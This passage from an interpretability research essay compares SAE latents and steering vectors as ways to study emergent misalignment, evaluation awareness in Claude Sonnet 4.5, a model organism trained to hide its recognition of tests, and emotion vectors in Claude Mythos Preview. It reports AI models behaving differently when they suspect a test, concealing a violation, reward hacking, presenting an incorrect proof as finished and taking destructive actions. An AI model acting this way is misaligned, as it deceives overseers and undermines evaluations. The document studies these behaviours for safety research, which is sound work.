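| Extreme-sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The heads clearly contribute to the trait, and replacing them did not reduce coherence. However, the test used only nine prompts, and the effect was much smaller in the medical model than in the others. In the medical model, replacing the top five heads reduced misalignment by 10.6 percentage points more than replacing random heads did, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 20.2.

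The heads also accounted for only part of the movement towards the vector. When Haseeb and Tahir copied the top five heads into the original model together, they reproduced about 22% of the shift in the medical model, 48% in the financial model and 52% in the sports model. The rest could come from other heads or from the MLPs, which fine-tuning had also changed but which they did not trace.

Haseeb and Tahir also moved the three shared heads' outputs from one fine-tuned model to another and measured how strongly the receiving model preferred fixed misaligned answers over aligned ones. On average, the transplanted outputs had 59% to 119% of the effect of the receiving model's own. The heads seem to have similar effects in all three models, at least on these fixed answers, which the medical model wrote.

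But even these heads may not be where the trait originates. A head's output depends on the activations it receives, so a change at an earlier layer can affect the output of a head that fine-tuning barely altered. Haseeb and Tahir state that they could trace the direction at layer 23, but that this does not show where misalignment first arises. They add that their method doesn't isolate the weight changes responsible.

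If ablating the vector works at layer 23 and ablating latents fails at layer 15, the choice of layer may explain the difference, rather than the SAE itself. The heads that write much of the direction are at layers 17 to 22, so an SAE at layer 15 decomposes the activation before they have contributed to it. It might contain latents for the inputs those heads use, which could look quite different from latents for the trait. A researcher could test this by training an SAE at layer 23, replacing the shared heads' outputs and checking which latents change.

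### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes one of the few experiments to use both kinds of target. Researchers wanted to know whether the model behaved well in safety tests partly because it recognised them as tests. Sonnet 4.5 is a production model, so they did not plant this property and have no known answer to check their results against.

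One study chose ten SAE latents, such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream", and computed four contrastive vectors. Each vector was the difference between the activations at the end of two prompts. In one pair, one prompt described the assistant as being tested and the other described it as talking with a user. These vectors resemble mean differences, but each came from a single pair of prompts, without averaging to reduce the influence of the exact wording.

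The researchers steered negatively with each target at every token. The main test had 100 scenarios that gave the model a chance to misbehave, such as by deleting evidence. Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 said it suspected a test in over 80% of them and never took the harmful action. Every latent and vector significantly reduced these statements. Some also led to harmful actions, in up to 8–9% of scenarios, but many did not. Ten random latents reduced the statements less and never led to harmful actions.

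Harmful actions rose only to a few percent in scenarios about sabotaging research and stayed at zero in scenarios about financial crime. But in longer simulated conversations, the latent for fake or suspicious content and the vector for fictional versus real scenarios each increased several kinds of concerning behaviour.

Anthropic found some of the latents by looking for decoder directions that aligned with the contrastive vectors, so the two methods did not reach their shared result independently. The steering strengths weren't matched either, because Anthropic scaled all the latents to the same length but multiplied the contrastive vectors by a constant, so the vectors still differed in length. The random latents had the same length as the chosen latents, which made them a weaker control for the vectors.

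Anthropic gives two explanations for why some targets changed behaviour and others didn't. Some targets may affect whether the model mentions a test, while others affect whether it recognises one. Alternatively, a target may combine awareness of tests with a tendency to behave well, so that suppressing it weakens both. Anthropic considers the second explanation less likely because neither the prompts nor the latents' most activating examples refer to ethics, but can't rule it out. The cross-test would help here too, by showing whether suppressing a vector also stops the latents from activating.

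A model organism provides the known answer this experiment lacks. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer when it recognised an evaluation, without mentioning the evaluation in its reasoning. When the prompt identified it as the kind of model that does this, it produced the sign on 99.7% of MMLU questions but only 5% of harmful requests from a safety test. When the prompt also said it was being evaluated, the rate on harmful requests rose to 94.3%.

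Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the sign from earlier activations, using ten linear probes among other methods. None of the ten was reliable, including the seven built from differences between means, yet one of the mean-difference vectors worked well for steering. A vector that changes evaluation-related behaviour may therefore be poor at detecting when the model recognises an evaluation. The probes came from the original model, so fine-tuning may have changed the representation they relied on. Donnelly and colleagues did not test SAE latents, and doing so would be a useful next step for this organism.

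### Emotion vectors in Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview, another production model from Anthropic, shows how a disagreement between the two methods can stay hidden when researchers apply them to different behaviours. One of Anthropic's methods uses emotion vectors, which Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) developed on Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*.

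Sofroniew and colleagues had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average across emotions. They then removed the directions along which activations varied most in emotionally neutral text. This reduced the influence of unrelated properties, though they say some probably remained. Steering with the vectors changed which tasks the model said it preferred, and they report that the vectors also affect misaligned behaviour such as blackmail and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored).

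Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, points out that Anthropic did not report both emotion vectors and SAE latents on some of the most important episodes:

| Behaviour of Mythos Preview | Emotion vectors reported | SAE latents reported |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive actions | Yes | Yes |
| Concealing a violation | No | Yes |
| Reward hacking after repeated failure | Yes | No |

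This leaves two explanations open. The model may have internal states that work somewhat like emotions and drive its behaviour. Or it may represent its situation, such as having few options left or being monitored, and the emotion vectors may capture only the part that people usually describe in emotional terms. Steering could work in either case, because a desperation vector would also push the model towards representing a desperate situation.

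Peiris favours the second explanation, partly because the results for emotion vectors seem to conflict. Vectors for positive emotions increased destructive actions and those for negative emotions reduced them, yet activity along the desperation vector rose before reward hacking. In one episode, the hope and satisfaction vectors became more active while the model presented an incorrect proof. Peiris argues that this makes more sense if the vectors reflect a situation where the work appears finished.

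These arguments are suggestive at best. Different emotions could lead to different kinds of misbehaviour, and a model could represent satisfaction because it wrongly takes its proof to be correct. Peiris objects that the emotional account is hard to disprove if it allows a different emotion for each behaviour. But the situational account has the same problem unless it specifies in advance which situations should produce which behaviour.

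Peiris suggests measuring the emotion vectors during the concealment episodes. If they stay flat while the latents for concealment and strategic manipulation are strongly active, the emotion vectors are missing something important. If the vectors and latents rise and fall together, that supports the emotional account. Peiris also suggests measuring latents during the reward-hacking episodes. If latents related to reward hacking become active before the desperation vector or at the same time, desperation may only accompany the cause of the reward hacking.

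Peiris also proposes a geometric check, which measures the cosine similarity between a latent and its nearest emotion vectors. The similarity is about 0.13 for a latent for unsafe code, and nobody has published it for the concealment latents. This check would be less informative than the measurements, because the latents that Arditi and Chen ablated had similarities of 0.08 to 0.14 with their mean-difference vector, and removing them still clearly affected misalignment.

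All of these tests measure activity, so even a clear result would not establish what causes the concealment. To test the cause, Anthropic could project out the space spanned by all 171 emotion vectors in one run, ablate the concealment latents in another, and check whether the model still conceals violations in each. If only ablating the latents stopped the concealment, and matched random controls had no effect, the emotion vectors would be the wrong target for removing it.
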